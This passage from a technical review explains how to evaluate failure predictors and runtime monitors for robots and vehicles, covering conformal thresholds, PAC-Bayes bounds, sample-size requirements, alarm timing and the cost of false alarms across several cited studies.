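Temperature scaling divides the log-odds of every prediction by one number, fitted on normal driving data. In Mao and colleagues' method, that number increases when a second network reconstructs the image poorly, which pulls the prediction toward 50%. They fitted this adjustment on disturbances other than darkness and blur, so the improvement did not depend on examples of either. The remaining errors of 0.08 to 0.17 are still around a hundred times the 0.1% threshold.

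Pulling predictions toward 50% suits this experiment because the car was off course in 29 to 57% of the disturbed frames. On a robot that rarely fails, doubling the temperature would raise a predicted failure probability of 0.1% to 3%, and the robot would raise an alarm on nearly every unusual image. These false alarms err on the safe side, but they could make the robot unusable in winter light.

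Recalibration also can't restore lost information. The original network's AUROC averaged 0.944 in normal driving and 0.676 in darkness. For predictions 50 frames ahead in darkness, it was 0.547, little better than chance. A predictor with so little information can be well calibrated only if it gives nearly every frame the same probability, much like the one that always gives 1%.

Engineers can recalibrate on labelled runs from the new conditions if they have them, but a robot working under new lighting for the first time has none. *VLAConf* (2026), which estimates whether a robot arm will complete its task, recalibrates separately for each altered set of test tasks before measuring the results. Its confidence stayed informative, but when the lighting or the wording of tasks changed, most of the error appears to have come from a few failed runs for which it had confidently predicted success.

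## Setting the threshold and proving a low missed-failure rate

Engineers can set a threshold even if the predictor's scores are not accurate probabilities. They record failures, choose a threshold that catches enough of them, and calculate how high the missed-failure rate could still be on new failures. The number of recorded failures limits how low a rate they can prove. A few dozen can support a claim of a 5% miss rate, but a claim of 0.1% takes at least about a thousand. These proofs assume that failures in use will resemble the recorded ones.

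### How many failures a test needs

Suppose a predictor with a fixed threshold has a true miss rate of m. If failures are independent, so that missing one does not change the chance of missing another, the predictor catches N failures in a row with probability (1 − m)^N. For m = 1% and N = 299 this is just under 5%. A predictor with a miss rate above 1% would therefore pass a test of 299 failures less than 5% of the time, and one that does pass has a miss rate of at most 1% with 95% confidence. In general the test needs

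N ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − m)

failures, which is close to 3/m when m is small.

| Miss rate to be shown | Failures needed, all caught | Independent images at 1% prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 5,900 |
| 1% | 299 | 29,900 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | about 300,000 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | about 3 million |

Good predictors often fail this test. One with a true miss rate of 0.5%, half the permitted rate, has only a 22% chance of catching 299 failures in a row. Engineers can allow one miss by testing on 473 failures, or two by testing on 628, and still show a miss rate of at most 1%. They have to fix both numbers in advance, because extending the test after each miss would give a bad predictor extra chances to pass.

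The example predictor missed 50 of 1,000 failures. The exact 95% binomial interval contains every miss rate for which the probability of 50 or more misses and the probability of 50 or fewer are both at least 2.5%. It runs from 3.7% to 6.5%, or 37 to 65 undetected failures per 1,000 failures.

That interval is valid only if the 1,000 failures are independent, and images from one burst are not. If each burst has b images, and ρ is the correlation between misses within a burst, then N failed images carry about as much information as

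N / (1 + (b − 1)ρ)

independent ones. For 40 bursts of 25 images, a correlation of 0.5 reduces 1,000 failures to 77. If the predictor always catches or misses a burst as a whole, the correlation is 1 and there are only 40 independent failures. Missing two complete bursts is then 2 misses in 40, and the exact interval runs from 0.6% to 17%.

Bursts also lengthen the test. At 10 images per second, 300,000 images take a little over eight hours. With 40 bursts per run, collecting 2,995 bursts takes about 75 runs, or 208 hours. Even 208 hours may be too few, because bursts in the same run can share the same low sun or dirty lens. Counting one failure per run is the most cautious choice.

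### Setting the threshold from recorded failures

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that can turn a list of recorded failures into a threshold with a guaranteed miss rate. Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction*, applied it to warnings that another car will come too close and that a robot's grasp will fail. The method works with any score and any yes-or-no definition of failure, so engineers can also use it for perception errors above a bound. Leaving aside a correction for tied scores, it has four steps:

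1. Record N failures and the predictor's score for each.
2. Choose the highest acceptable miss rate, ε.
3. Find the largest whole number k for which k/(N + 1) is at most ε.
4. Set the threshold at the k-th lowest of the recorded scores.

The proof assumes only that the recorded failures and a new one are exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally likely. The new failure is then equally likely to take any of the N + 1 places in the combined ranking. The predictor misses it only if it takes one of the k lowest places, which happens with probability k/(N + 1).

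The five failures among the ten images used to explain AUROC scored 0.33, 0.65, 0.76, 0.91 and 0.97. A threshold of 0.33 catches all five, but guarantees only a miss rate of at most 1/6 (17%). A threshold of 0.65 misses one of the five (20%) and guarantees a miss rate of at most 2/6 (33%). Schirmer and colleagues use an equivalent formula for their language-model monitors, (misses + 1)/(N + 1), which assumes one extra miss.

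With k = 1, the guaranteed miss rate is 1/(N + 1). No threshold from the list can improve on this, because the new failure may score lower than all the recorded ones. Guaranteeing a 1% miss rate therefore requires at least 99 recorded failures, and 0.1% requires 999. Engineers who want a lower rate from the same list have to raise alarms regardless of the score. Luo and colleagues prove that any rule based only on the ranking then has a false-alarm rate of at least 1 − (N + 1)ε. For a 1% miss rate from 25 failures, the false-alarm rate is at least 74%.

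For the driving test, Luo and colleagues used about 50 to 70 recorded dangerous situations and a network that predicts where nearby cars will go. They took only one trajectory from each driving scene because trajectories within a scene are correlated. Over 100 random splits of the data, the average miss rate stayed within the guarantee, and on one of the two datasets the false-alarm rate was well below 1%. In the grasping test, the miss rate matched its target at both 5% and 10%, with false-alarm rates of 11% and 4% respectively.

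They then replaced the grasping score with random numbers. The miss rate stayed within the guarantee, but the system raised false alarms on 90 to 95% of good grasps. A miss-rate guarantee therefore doesn't show that the predictor works, since a system that always raises an alarm meets any target. Engineers also have to report the false-alarm rate at the same threshold. They can measure it on separate correct outputs, which are usually plentiful.

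### An average over calibration sets

The conformal guarantee is an average over all the lists of failures that engineers might have recorded. If many teams each record 99 failures and set the threshold at the lowest score, their miss rates average 1%, but 37% of the teams have miss rates above 1%, and about 5% have miss rates above 3%. A team cannot tell from its own list whether it is one of them.

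A guarantee with 95% confidence requires at least 95% of the teams to meet the target. The next table compares four ways of setting a threshold. Its last column gives the false-alarm rate at the average miss rate for the predictor with an AUROC of 0.99 whose scores follow two bell curves of equal width.

| Recorded failures | Threshold | Average miss rate | Chance that the miss rate exceeds 1% | False-alarm rate |
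|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99 | lowest score | 1% | 37% | 17% |
| 299 | lowest score | 0.33% | 5% | 28% |
| 999 | 10th-lowest score | 1% | 46% | 17% |
| 999 | 5th-lowest score | 0.5% | 3% | 24% |

Collecting more failures is not enough to turn a limit on the average missed-failure rate into a 95% guarantee. With 999 failures and the threshold set at the 10th-lowest score, nearly half of the teams still miss more than 1% of failures, although few exceed 1% by much. To get that guarantee, the engineers have to choose a lower threshold and accept more false alarms. Schirmer and colleagues found a similar tradeoff in their tests, where thresholds with a high-confidence limit on false alarms caught fewer unsafe outputs than thresholds with an average limit.

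If the threshold is the lowest score among N recorded failures, its true miss rate exceeds ε with probability (1 − ε)^N. This is the formula for a test with no misses, and it holds even though the same failures set the threshold. So 299 failures are enough to show with 95% confidence that the miss rate is at most 1%, about three times as many as the average guarantee needs. Luo and colleagues argue that high confidence requires far more, with the number of failures growing as 1/ε² instead of 1/ε. They base this on Hoeffding's inequality, which would require about 15,000 failures for the same 1% miss rate because it ignores how much less a count varies when the rate is close to zero.

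Luo and colleagues also call the variation between their 100 splits very low, citing a variance of 0.0014 at a target miss rate of 6%. That is a standard deviation of 3.7 percentage points, more than half the target. Part of the spread comes from the limited number of failures in the test sets, but an engineer with about 50 failures could easily get a miss rate several points off the target.

A guarantee on the average miss rate may be enough for an authority that approves many separately calibrated robots. It is much weaker for a company that calibrates once and copies the threshold to 1,000 drones, because an unrepresentative set of calibration failures could give all 1,000 the same high miss rate.

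### A quadcopter with 25 unsafe runs

Feldman, Vincent and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction*, applied the method to whole runs. They simulated a quadcopter whose controller had no information about the obstacles in the room. The quadcopter crashed on 52% of its runs. From each of 25 unsafe runs, they kept the quadcopter's state (its position, orientation and velocity) at the point where the run became unsafe. A new state scored as dangerous if it was close to one of these states and far from the states in safe runs.

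Calibration normally needs failures that weren't used to build the score. Feldman and colleagues measured each of the 25 states against the other 24, so they didn't have to set any aside, and proved that the guarantee still holds. Because all 25 count toward calibration, the lowest miss rate they can guarantee is 1/26, or 3.8%. They compared this with ordinary classifiers trained on 15 of the unsafe runs and calibrated on the other 10, for which the limit is 1/11, or 9.1%. The best classifier, a random forest, avoided false alarms about as well as their method.

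The guarantee holds for whole runs even though the states within a run are correlated. Each run ends when it becomes unsafe and supplies one final state, and final states from different runs are independent. A run with no alarm at any point also has none at its final state, so the miss rate per run can't exceed the miss rate for final states. Feldman and colleagues repeated the experiment 20 times, each time using 25 new unsafe runs and testing on 500 runs. The share of runs that crashed without an alarm stayed within the guarantee at every target.

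Another test used a quadcopter that steers by camera through a gate. A person watched 200 simulated flights and stopped 45 that seemed likely to miss the gate. With 30 of those 45 used for calibration, the average missed-failure rate on the remaining flights was again below every target.

This guarantee does not cover how early the alarm comes, so an alarm in the final state counts as a detection even if that state is the collision. Feldman and colleagues suggest labelling runs as unsafe some steps before the failure, which gives a fallback more time if the labeller chooses the moment well.

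To limit the probability η that a run becomes unsafe without an alarm, engineers can set ε, the miss rate among unsafe runs, to η/β, where β is the share of runs that become unsafe. Calibration then needs about 1/ε = β/η unsafe runs, and collecting them takes about 1/η runs in total, whatever the value of β. The total doesn't depend on β because a robot that rarely fails can tolerate a higher miss rate but needs more runs to produce each failure. For example, a limit of one undetected failure in 10,000 runs takes about 10,000 runs for an average guarantee and 30,000 for one with 95% confidence.

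Engineers can shorten the wait by provoking failures in a simulator or on a test track. Luo and colleagues point out that the calibration uses only failures, so the number of successes collected with them doesn't matter. The provoked failures still have to resemble the ones that would occur in use.

### PAC-Bayes bounds on both errors

Farid, Snyder and colleagues (2022), in *Failure Prediction with Statistical Guarantees for Vision-Based Robot Control*, obtained guarantees that hold with high confidence and cover missed failures and false alarms. They used PAC-Bayes theory, where PAC stands for "probably approximately correct". Their training produces a probability distribution over neural networks instead of one network. They first trained a starting distribution, the prior, on one set of simulated runs, and then adjusted it on a second set of N runs to get the final distribution. With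 probability at least 1 − δ over that second set, the final distribution satisfies

expected error ≤ training error + √((KL + ln(2√N/δ)) / 2N)

where KL measures how far the final distribution has moved from the prior. The error for a run is 1 if the predictor misses a failure or raises a false alarm, and 0 otherwise. Each run counts as one data point, so correlated images within a run do no harm.

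Farid and colleagues tested the method on a drone that avoids obstacles using depth images and on a robot arm that picks up mugs. They used 10,000 drone runs for the prior and another 10,000 for the bound, and 5,000 arm runs for each. The table shows how often the predictor missed a failure or raised a false alarm.

| Task | Robot's failure rate | Guaranteed error | Error in simulation | Errors on the real robot |
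|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone, obstacles placed at random | 25.3% | 12.8% | 10.1% | 1 of 15 |
| Drone, obstacles hidden behind others | 51.4% | 15.4% | 12.5% | 2 of 15 |
| Arm, best policy | 12.4% | 8.7% | 5.8% | 2 of 30 |
| Arm, middle policy | 22.3% | 13.0% | 10.1% | 4 of 30 |
| Arm, worst policy | 48.5% | 14.2% | 11.8% | 4 of 30 |

The bounds are close to the simulated errors, but a bound on total error is of little use when failures are rare. A predictor that never raised an alarm would be wrong on only 12.4% of the best arm policy's runs. Farid and colleagues give an artificial example in which never raising an alarm minimises total error when failures make up 12.5% of runs or less.

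They therefore also derived separate bounds for the miss rate and the false-alarm rate, with a weight that lets designers trade one against the other. In simulation, the measured rates closely followed both bounds across a range of weights. The bound on the miss rate loosens quickly as failures become rarer, because it multiplies the square-root term by about one over the failure rate. With N = 10,000 and 95% confidence, that term is at least 2 percentage points. For a robot that fails on 1% of runs, the term is multiplied by about 100, so the bound exceeds 100% and gives no guarantee. Farid and colleagues acknowledge that robots with a success rate such as 99.9% may need far more data.

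The trials on real robots were too few to establish a low miss rate. The drone's predictors caught all 11 failures, which shows only that the miss rate is below 24%, with 95% confidence. The arm's predictors missed 2 of 23 failures.

Farid and colleagues criticise conformal prediction because its guarantee holds only on average, so many individual predictors exceed the target, as they show in an artificial example with a 5% target. They are right, but PAC-Bayes is more than engineers need if they already have a predictor and only have to set its threshold. Engineers can get the same kind of confidence about the miss rate by setting the threshold at the lowest score from 299 failures. PAC-Bayes is more useful for training a predictor, since its bound covers the trained distribution over predictors without a separate set of test runs.

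### Calibrating on the first failure of each run

Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone (2023), in *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC*, connected a calibrated threshold to a proof about the whole robot. Model predictive control (MPC) repeatedly plans a short stretch of motion and carries out only the first step. At every step, their controller also keeps a fallback plan that would bring the robot to a safe state without using the camera, for example by braking an aircraft to a stop. Both plans start with the same action, so the robot can switch to the fallback one step later.

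The controller tolerates any perception error within a fixed bound, so a failure has the same meaning here as in a perception contract. As long as the errors stay within the bound, a valid fallback plan exists. The predictor therefore needs to raise an alarm no later than the first failure of a run. Sinha and colleagues take that first failure from each calibration run and apply Luo and colleagues' algorithm to the scores. First failures from separate runs are independent, which avoids the problem of correlated images. With N such failures and a setting δ, they prove that

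P(run stays safe) ≥ 1 − δ − 1/(N + 1) − TV

where TV is the total variation distance between first failures in calibration and in use. It is the largest difference in the probability that the two give to any event, so it is 0 if they have the same distribution and 1 if they have nothing in common.

Unlike Feldman and colleagues' guarantee, this one covers the timing of the alarm, but it requires more assumptions. It assumes that the other sensors used by the fallback stay accurate, that disturbances such as wind stay within known limits, that the robot has a set of states it can safely stay in without the camera, and that the controller finds a valid plan at the start. Like Luo and colleagues' guarantee, it holds on average over calibration sets.

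Sinha and colleagues tested the method on a simulated taxiing aircraft that had to stay within 6 metres of the centreline. They trained its vision network on 40,000 images from clear mornings, then let rain, snow or darkness set in during the runs. An estimate counted as a failure if it was off by more than 1.3 metres or 7 degrees. They calibrated the threshold on 100 runs and tested it on 900 more with the same mix of weather.

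The miss rate stayed within the guarantee at every setting, and the false-alarm rate was near zero for target miss rates as low as 5%. With a guaranteed risk of at most 10%, the aircraft never left the runway. In more than 80% of the runs with an alarm, it would have left the runway without the fallback. These are strong results for 100 calibration runs, though the lowest miss rate that 100 runs could guarantee is about 1%. The method also cannot return to normal operation after an alarm, so one false alarm ends the mission.

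### Guarantees from successful runs

Many recent failure detectors for robot arms set their alarm thresholds using conformal prediction on successful runs instead of failed ones. Successful runs are easier to collect, but calibrating on them bounds the false-alarm rate rather than the missed-failure rate.

| Calibration data | Rate that the guarantee limits | How a useless predictor could meet it |
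|---|---|---|
| Failures or failed runs | Missed failures | Always raise an alarm |
| Correct outputs or successful runs | False alarms | Never raise an alarm |

*Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* (2026) sets its threshold using 19 successful runs per task and a 5% limit on false alarms. Since 1/(19 + 1) is exactly 5%, the threshold has to be the highest score reached in any of the 19 runs. A new successful run then triggers a false alarm with a probability of at most 5%, averaged over calibration sets. But for a single set of 19 runs, there is a 14% chance that the actual false-alarm rate is above 10%. The calibration does not limit missed failures, which the paper measures separately on failed runs.

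*Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) and *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) likewise limit the chance of any false alarm during a successful run. *Robot-WATCHDOG* also calibrates on normal runs, but it describes its error level as approximate because it omits the correction that turns N into N + 1. This correction can matter when there are only a few dozen runs.

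A "conformal guarantee" in a paper on failure detection may limit only false alarms, not missed failures. To show that both rates are low, engineers need data from both successes and failures. They can set the threshold using failures and then measure the false-alarm rate on successes, or set it using successes and then measure the missed-failure rate on failures. No calibration method can make both rates low if the predictor's scores for successes and failures overlap too much.

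### When deployment differs from calibration

Conformal and PAC-Bayes guarantees both assume that failures or runs in deployment come from the same distribution as those in the calibration data. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) gives reasons to doubt this for robots, including changing surroundings, worn hardware and drifting sensors, and concludes that its guarantee does not strictly hold in deployment. *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) restricts its guarantee to successful runs under familiar conditions. It also keeps its threshold constant throughout a run, because new conditions can change how fast the robot works, and a time-varying threshold would then no longer match the robot's progress.

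Feldman and colleagues tested the premise with a quadcopter that could crash into pillars in either half of a room, varying how often it started in each half. They calibrated on 25 unsafe runs with a target miss rate of 5%. When the calibration runs included crashes in both halves, even in a ratio of one to three, the miss rate stayed near 5% whatever the ratio in the test. When all the calibration crashes came from one half, the miss rate rose sharply as crashes in the other half became more common in the test.

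A threshold can therefore still meet its guaranteed miss rate when the known kinds of failure become more or less common, but may not when a new kind appears. Under Sinha and colleagues' bound, if 10% of failures in use are of a kind that never appeared in calibration, the total variation distance between calibration failures and failures in use is 0.1, and the guaranteed limit on the miss rate rises from 5% to 15%. Nobody can calculate this distance before deployment, because it depends on failures that have not happened yet.

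Acting on the alarms can also change which failures occur. When Feldman and colleagues forced the controller to avoid every state that their predictor classified as dangerous, the quadcopter still crashed on 32% of runs, mostly at the corners of obstacles, where few of the original crashes had happened. Keeping the original controller and switching to a fallback on each alarm reduced crashes to 14%, because the robot then behaves as it did in calibration until the first alarm. Sinha and colleagues avoid the problem by calibrating with the same controller and fallback that they use later. During the calibration runs, a supervisor that knows the true position triggers the fallback at the first failure.

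Engineers also have to measure false alarms on the real robot. One detector compared in *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) gave false alarms on about 60% of successful real-world runs.

Luo and colleagues suggest collecting a new calibration set when conditions change, which is feasible if a few dozen failures are enough. To show a miss rate of at most 1% with 95% confidence, however, each new set needs 299 independent failures, and the predictor must catch them all. A low overall miss rate can also hide a high one in a particular condition. If fog causes a tenth of all failures, a predictor that misses half of those and no others has an overall miss rate of 5%. To show a miss rate of at most 1% in each of five kinds of weather, engineers would need 299 failures for each, or 1,495 in total, again with none missed.

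## Measuring the monitored robot instead of the predictor

The metrics covered so far score a predictor on recorded outputs. To find out whether the predictor makes the robot safer, engineers can run the robot with and without it, usually in simulation, and compare the results. In several such tests, predictors with good scores prevented few accidents or had drawbacks that outweighed their benefits, often because their alarms came too late or interrupted runs that would have gone well.

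### Safety gain, residual hazard and availability cost

Guérin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, proposed three measures of what a monitor does to the system around it. A monitor here is a predictor with a fixed threshold. They give every situation a safety return, which adds up how safe the system is from that moment to the end of the run, and a mission return, which adds up its progress. Averaged over all situations:

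safety gain = safety return with the monitor − safety return without it

residual hazard = safety return with perfect perception − safety return with the monitor

availability cost = mission return without the monitor − mission return with it

Safety gain and residual hazard add up to the hazard of the unmonitored system, because the return with the monitor cancels out.

Nobody can compute these returns exactly for a real robot, so evaluators have to approximate them. The simplest approximation counts every error equally. An undetected failure gets a safety return of 0 and a false alarm gets a mission return of 0, while everything else gets 1. With prevalence π, recall r and false-alarm rate F, the measures then reduce to familiar rates:

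safety gain = πr

residual hazard = π(1 − r)

availability cost = (1 − π)F

For the example robot, the three values are 0.0095, 0.0005 and 0.099. Here the residual hazard is the probability of an undetected failure, and all three values can be calculated from the prevalence and operating point. They add information only when the returns come from what the robot does after an alarm.

### A simulated car and a landing drone

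Guérin and colleagues used the driving simulator CARLA to compare both ways of scoring. In each of 53 runs, a pedestrian stepped out from between parked cars in front of the test car. Twelve kinds of disturbance, such as smoke and sun flare, degraded the camera images. The car braked when its object detector found a pedestrian in the danger zone ahead. It also braked when the monitor flagged poor contrast or implausible changes in detections between frames.

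| What they scored | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector errors on single images | 0.187 | 0.060 | 0.065 |
| Accidents and time spent driving | 0.075 | 0.075 | 0.800 |

The top row corresponds to a recall of about 76% and a false-alarm rate of about 9%, which looks respectable. In the bottom row, 15% of runs would have ended in an accident without the monitor. The monitor prevented half of those accidents, but the car lost 80% of its available driving time because an alarm ended the run. If false alarms were independent, a rate of 9% would stop the car after about 12 of 220 images on average.

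These results are from 2022 and do not describe current detectors or monitors. They are also imprecise, since 15% of 53 runs is only eight accidents. If the monitor prevented four of the eight, the 95% confidence interval for the share it prevents would be 16% to 84%. The simulated car stopped instantly, which made late alarms look more useful than they would be on a road.

False alarms can also reduce safety directly. *Evaluation of Runtime Monitoring for UAV Emergency Landing* (Guérin, Delmas and Guiochet, 2022) presents a system for emergency drone landings in cities. A network labels every pixel of one image taken from about 50 metres up, and the system ranks circular landing sites that appear free of roads, cars and buildings. A monitor checks the best site by running the network again on a sharper image of it. If the monitor rejects the site, the system tries the next one. If the monitor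 rejects them all, the drone stops its motors and opens a parachute where it is, which may be above a road.

Guérin and colleagues scored this monitor on 70 aerial images and five degraded versions of each. When they scored single sites, its safety gain was 0.805 and its residual hazard was 0.195. These add up to one, so they appear to be the recall and the missed-failure rate. When they scored the safety of the site finally chosen, the gain was 0.108 and the residual hazard was 0.212, so the monitor removed only about a third of the original hazard. The gain was negative on some images because the monitor had rejected the only safe site.

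### Per-image rates with system-level names

Some published safety gains do not come from a test of the whole system. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, used all three measures for a network that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft, but they scored each image separately. One of their monitors checks the aircraft's position and attitude against the planned approach, another checks brightness, saturation and two other image properties, and a third checks the network's internal activations. The network was wrong on 20.2% of the 2,212 synthetic test images. The last two columns here follow from their figures.

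| Monitor | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost | Recall | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position and attitude | 0.046 | 0.156 | 0.159 | 23% | 20% |
| Image properties | 0.041 | 0.161 | 0.150 | 20% | 19% |
| Internal activations | 0.040 | 0.162 | 0.066 | 20% | 8% |
| All together | 0.097 | 0.105 | 0.311 | 48% | 39% |

Dario and colleagues conclude that availability is still too low for safety-critical use. Detection is also weak. Together, the monitors reject 41% of all images and catch 48% of the errors, while rejecting images at random at the same rate would catch 41%. Weak detection is less of a fault in the position monitor, which is meant to enforce operating conditions whether or not the network is wrong.

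On images with the strongest artificial noise, the image-property monitor had a residual hazard of zero. Its safety gain of 0.816 and availability cost of 0.184 add up to one, so it rejected every image. Dario and colleagues consider a high rejection rate acceptable because such corruption is rare. Whether it is acceptable on a particular approach depends on what the aircraft can do without a runway position, which they did not simulate.

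In *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving*, Salvi, Trapp and Weiss (2025) scored monitors for a car's object detector twice, first on all missed objects and then only on misses that could lead to a crash into a stopped car. They recommend their own monitor because its availability cost on the dangerous misses was 0.03, far lower than its rivals', but its safety gain there was 0.0, so it caught none of them. Safety gain plus residual hazard should also be the same for every monitor of one detector on the same images, yet on all missed objects the sum varies from 0.396 to 0.475, so small differences between their monitors mean little.

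### Alarms that come too late

In *Dual Stress*, Chahine, Abanes and colleagues (2026) counted an alarm as a success only if it came at least 0.1 seconds before the last moment at which braking could prevent the collision. They simulated a small self-driving car crossing the paths of six other cars. Their two monitors use data from the controller and the positions of the other cars rather than camera images. One measures how hard the controller has to work to avoid a collision, and the other combines 15 checks of distance, closing speed and similar quantities. They tuned the alarm thresholds to a false-alarm limit of 10% on harmless scenarios.

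Of 309 collisions that braking could have prevented, the controller-based monitor gave a timely alarm in 213 and the distance-based one in 146. At least one of them did so in 231. In the other 78, an alarm came after the deadline for braking, by a median of 0.05 seconds. Counting these late alarms as successes would have raised the combined monitors' recall from 75% to 100%.

Chahine and colleagues then reran the 85 collisions for which only the controller-based monitor had given a timely alarm, braking fully from the moment of the alarm. The car avoided 82 of them. This is much better evidence than an "in time" label, though they have not yet tested how many collisions the car would avoid by braking at moments without an alarm. When they delayed the sensor readings by a tenth of a second, the number of preventable collisions rose from 309 to 969. A failure predictor that delays the controller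 while it computes could therefore cause collisions.

Tests made up almost entirely of emergencies have a different weakness, which is that they measure false alarms imprecisely. *Corridor-Based Monitoring and Emergency Braking Decision for Automated Vehicle Safety* (2026) calculates recall only over collisions that perfectly timed braking could avoid. In trials with a braking car ahead, its monitor missed just 75 of 140,292 such collisions. But only 18 of those trials required no braking, and the monitor braked in four of them, so the true false-alarm rate could be anywhere from 6% to 48%.

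In *VLA-FAIL*, Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues (2026) built timing into a metric for robot arms that covers all thresholds. The penalized detection time of a failed run is the fraction of the run that has passed when the alarm comes, or 1 if no alarm comes. They average this over failed runs at each threshold, plot it against precision, and take the area under the curve, called AUCPDT. Lower is better. Without precision, a detector that always raises an alarm at the start would have a perfect score.

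AUCPDT can reverse a ranking based on accuracy alone. On simulated tasks with the robot policy X-VLA, an older detector called STAC had an area under the precision-recall curve of 1.00 and an AUCPDT of 0.31. Seligmann and colleagues' detector scored 0.94 and 0.18. It was less accurate, but its lower AUCPDT means it tended to raise the alarm sooner.

Elapsed time still doesn't show whether an alarm is early enough. A detector that raises the alarm halfway through every failed run has an average penalized detection time of 0.5, and so does one that raises it at the start of half the failed runs and never in the others. If the robot can recover until 60% of the run has passed, the first detector gives a useful alarm in every failed run and the second in only half. The metric also treats a missed failure as an alarm at the end of the run, on the assumption that someone will notice the failure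 then. This scoring is reasonable for an arm that drops a block, but not for a drone that hits a tree.

### Branching the same run

An alarm is useful only if acting on it leads to a better result than ignoring it. In *RESCUE*, Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026) tested this directly by saving the complete state of a simulated robot arm and its control policy at regular points in a run. They could then return to any checkpoint and try different actions from the same state.

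The arm used one of two vision-language-action models, OpenVLA-OFT or π0.5, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues recorded 1,562 runs, of which 262 failed, and replayed parts of them in 128,340 branches. In some branches the policy continued, and in the rest the arm froze briefly, lowered and opened its gripper if necessary, and drew back before the policy resumed. They evaluated a third option, stopping and resetting the task, by calculation.

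A checkpoint counts as recoverable if the estimated chance of completing the task from it is at least 50%. The estimate is deliberately cautious because most checkpoints had only four branches, though those with close results had up to 16. The table shows how many failed runs had at least one recoverable checkpoint.

| Policy and conditions | Failed runs | Recoverable by continuing | Recoverable with the scripted recovery |
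|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT, altered tasks | 66 | 14 | 33 |
| π0.5, altered tasks | 55 | 25 | 25 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, moderate noise in its movements | 51 | 50 | 43 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, stronger noise in its movements | 87 | 51 | 41 |

The same recovery manoeuvre helped in one setting and did harm in others. The deadline for an alarm depends on the fallback, so no monitor can have a fixed one. For OpenVLA-OFT on altered tasks, the median last recoverable checkpoint was step 44 of 220 if the policy continued and step 64 with the scripted recovery.

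When the only option was to continue, every monitor tested raised its alarm after the last recoverable checkpoint in more than half of the runs that had both an alarm and such a checkpoint. However, alarms raised at random times also came too late in about 73% of the recoverable OpenVLA-OFT failures. The opportunity to recover ends so early in these tasks that late alarms alone do not show that a monitor is worse than chance.

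### How many false alarms a robot can afford

Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues also derived the highest false-alarm rate at which stopping on an alarm is no worse than never intervening. They measure all losses in resets, where one reset means returning the robot and objects to their starting positions. They assume that a typical successful run, which takes 97 steps, is equivalent to a tenth of a reset. Their inputs below are for OpenVLA-OFT on altered tasks, with a monitor that counts the time since the arm last made progress.

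| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| p | share of runs that fail | 0.1372 |
| r | share of failed runs with an alarm | 0.879 |
| c | cost of one step, in resets | 0.1 / 97 = 0.00103 |
| T | length of a failed run | 220 steps |
| a | average time of alarms in failed runs | step 133.0 |
| b | average time of false alarms | step 61.9 |
| L | average length the falsely stopped runs would have had | 116.0 steps |
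| C | expected cost of completing a task without the monitor | 0.2972 resets |

The break-even false-alarm rate is

f* = p/(1 − p) × rc(T − a) / (1 + c(b − L) + C)

The numerator contains the saving from a detected failure. An alarm at step 133 saves the remaining 87 steps, worth 0.09 resets. It does not save the reset itself, because a failed run needs one anyway. A false alarm costs a reset that the robot didn't need and a new attempt, less the 54 steps that the interrupted run would still have taken. That comes to 1 + 0.297 − 0.056 = 1.24 resets, so one false alarm cancels the savings from about 14 detected failures. There are 0.159 failed runs for every successful one, which gives

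f* = 0.159 × 0.879 × 0.0897 / 1.241 = 1.01%

The monitor had a target false-alarm rate of 5%, but its rate on new runs was 7.25%. Acting on its alarms therefore raised the expected effort per completed task, measured in resets, by 0.0835, or 28% (95% confidence interval 0.029 to 0.139 resets). With π0.5, the break-even false-alarm rate was 0.45% and the actual rate was 7.04%. Even a detector that stopped every failed run at its first step would break even only if it raised false alarms on no more than 2.8 to 3.3% of successful runs with OpenVLA-OFT, or 2.0 to 2.4% with π0.5.

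### Metrics that approved the wrong monitors

Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues then checked whether these monitors would have failed the usual metrics. For each of 15 combinations of a monitor and a test condition, they computed five metrics: three versions of AUROC, AUCPDT, and the share of alarms that came before the last recoverable checkpoint. A monitor passed a metric if the 95% confidence interval lay entirely on the good side of a reference value. Monitors passed in 61 of the 75 cases, but none of the 15 combinations passed the cost comparison with never intervening.

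A fake monitor with access to the correct answers passed the cost test in all four conditions, so the test was possible to pass. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues point out that the 75 verdicts are not independent, because the metrics are related and the test sets overlap. The counts of 61 and zero apply to this experiment and shouldn't be read as general approval rates.

Comparing a monitor with random alarms was too lenient a test. Five of the 15 combinations did better than equally frequent random alarms, but so did the progress monitor with its scores deliberately reversed, in all four conditions. A timer that stopped every unfinished run at step 168 added only 0.0038 resets per completed task, while the real progress monitor added 0.0835. Engineers should at least compare a monitor's results with those of no monitor and of a simple timer.

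The monitors had higher estimated costs than never intervening, for different reasons. The progress monitor's alarms came too late to save much time. A monitor modelled on *SAFE* ranked the runs well. However, Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues had set its threshold for 5% false alarms on validation data, and the rate averaged 26.5% on new tasks. Another monitor, which measures how much the policy's sampled actions disagree, raised false alarms on only 2.3% of successful runs, but its estimated cost was still slightly higher than that of never intervening.

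Choosing the threshold to minimise cost didn't help much. In five of eight combinations of a monitor and a response, the chosen threshold produced no alarms on the test runs. Switching from a reset to the scripted recovery cut the extra cost by a factor of 3 to 13. But on the two main test conditions, no monitor with either response had a clearly lower cost than never intervening.

### Run length as a confounder

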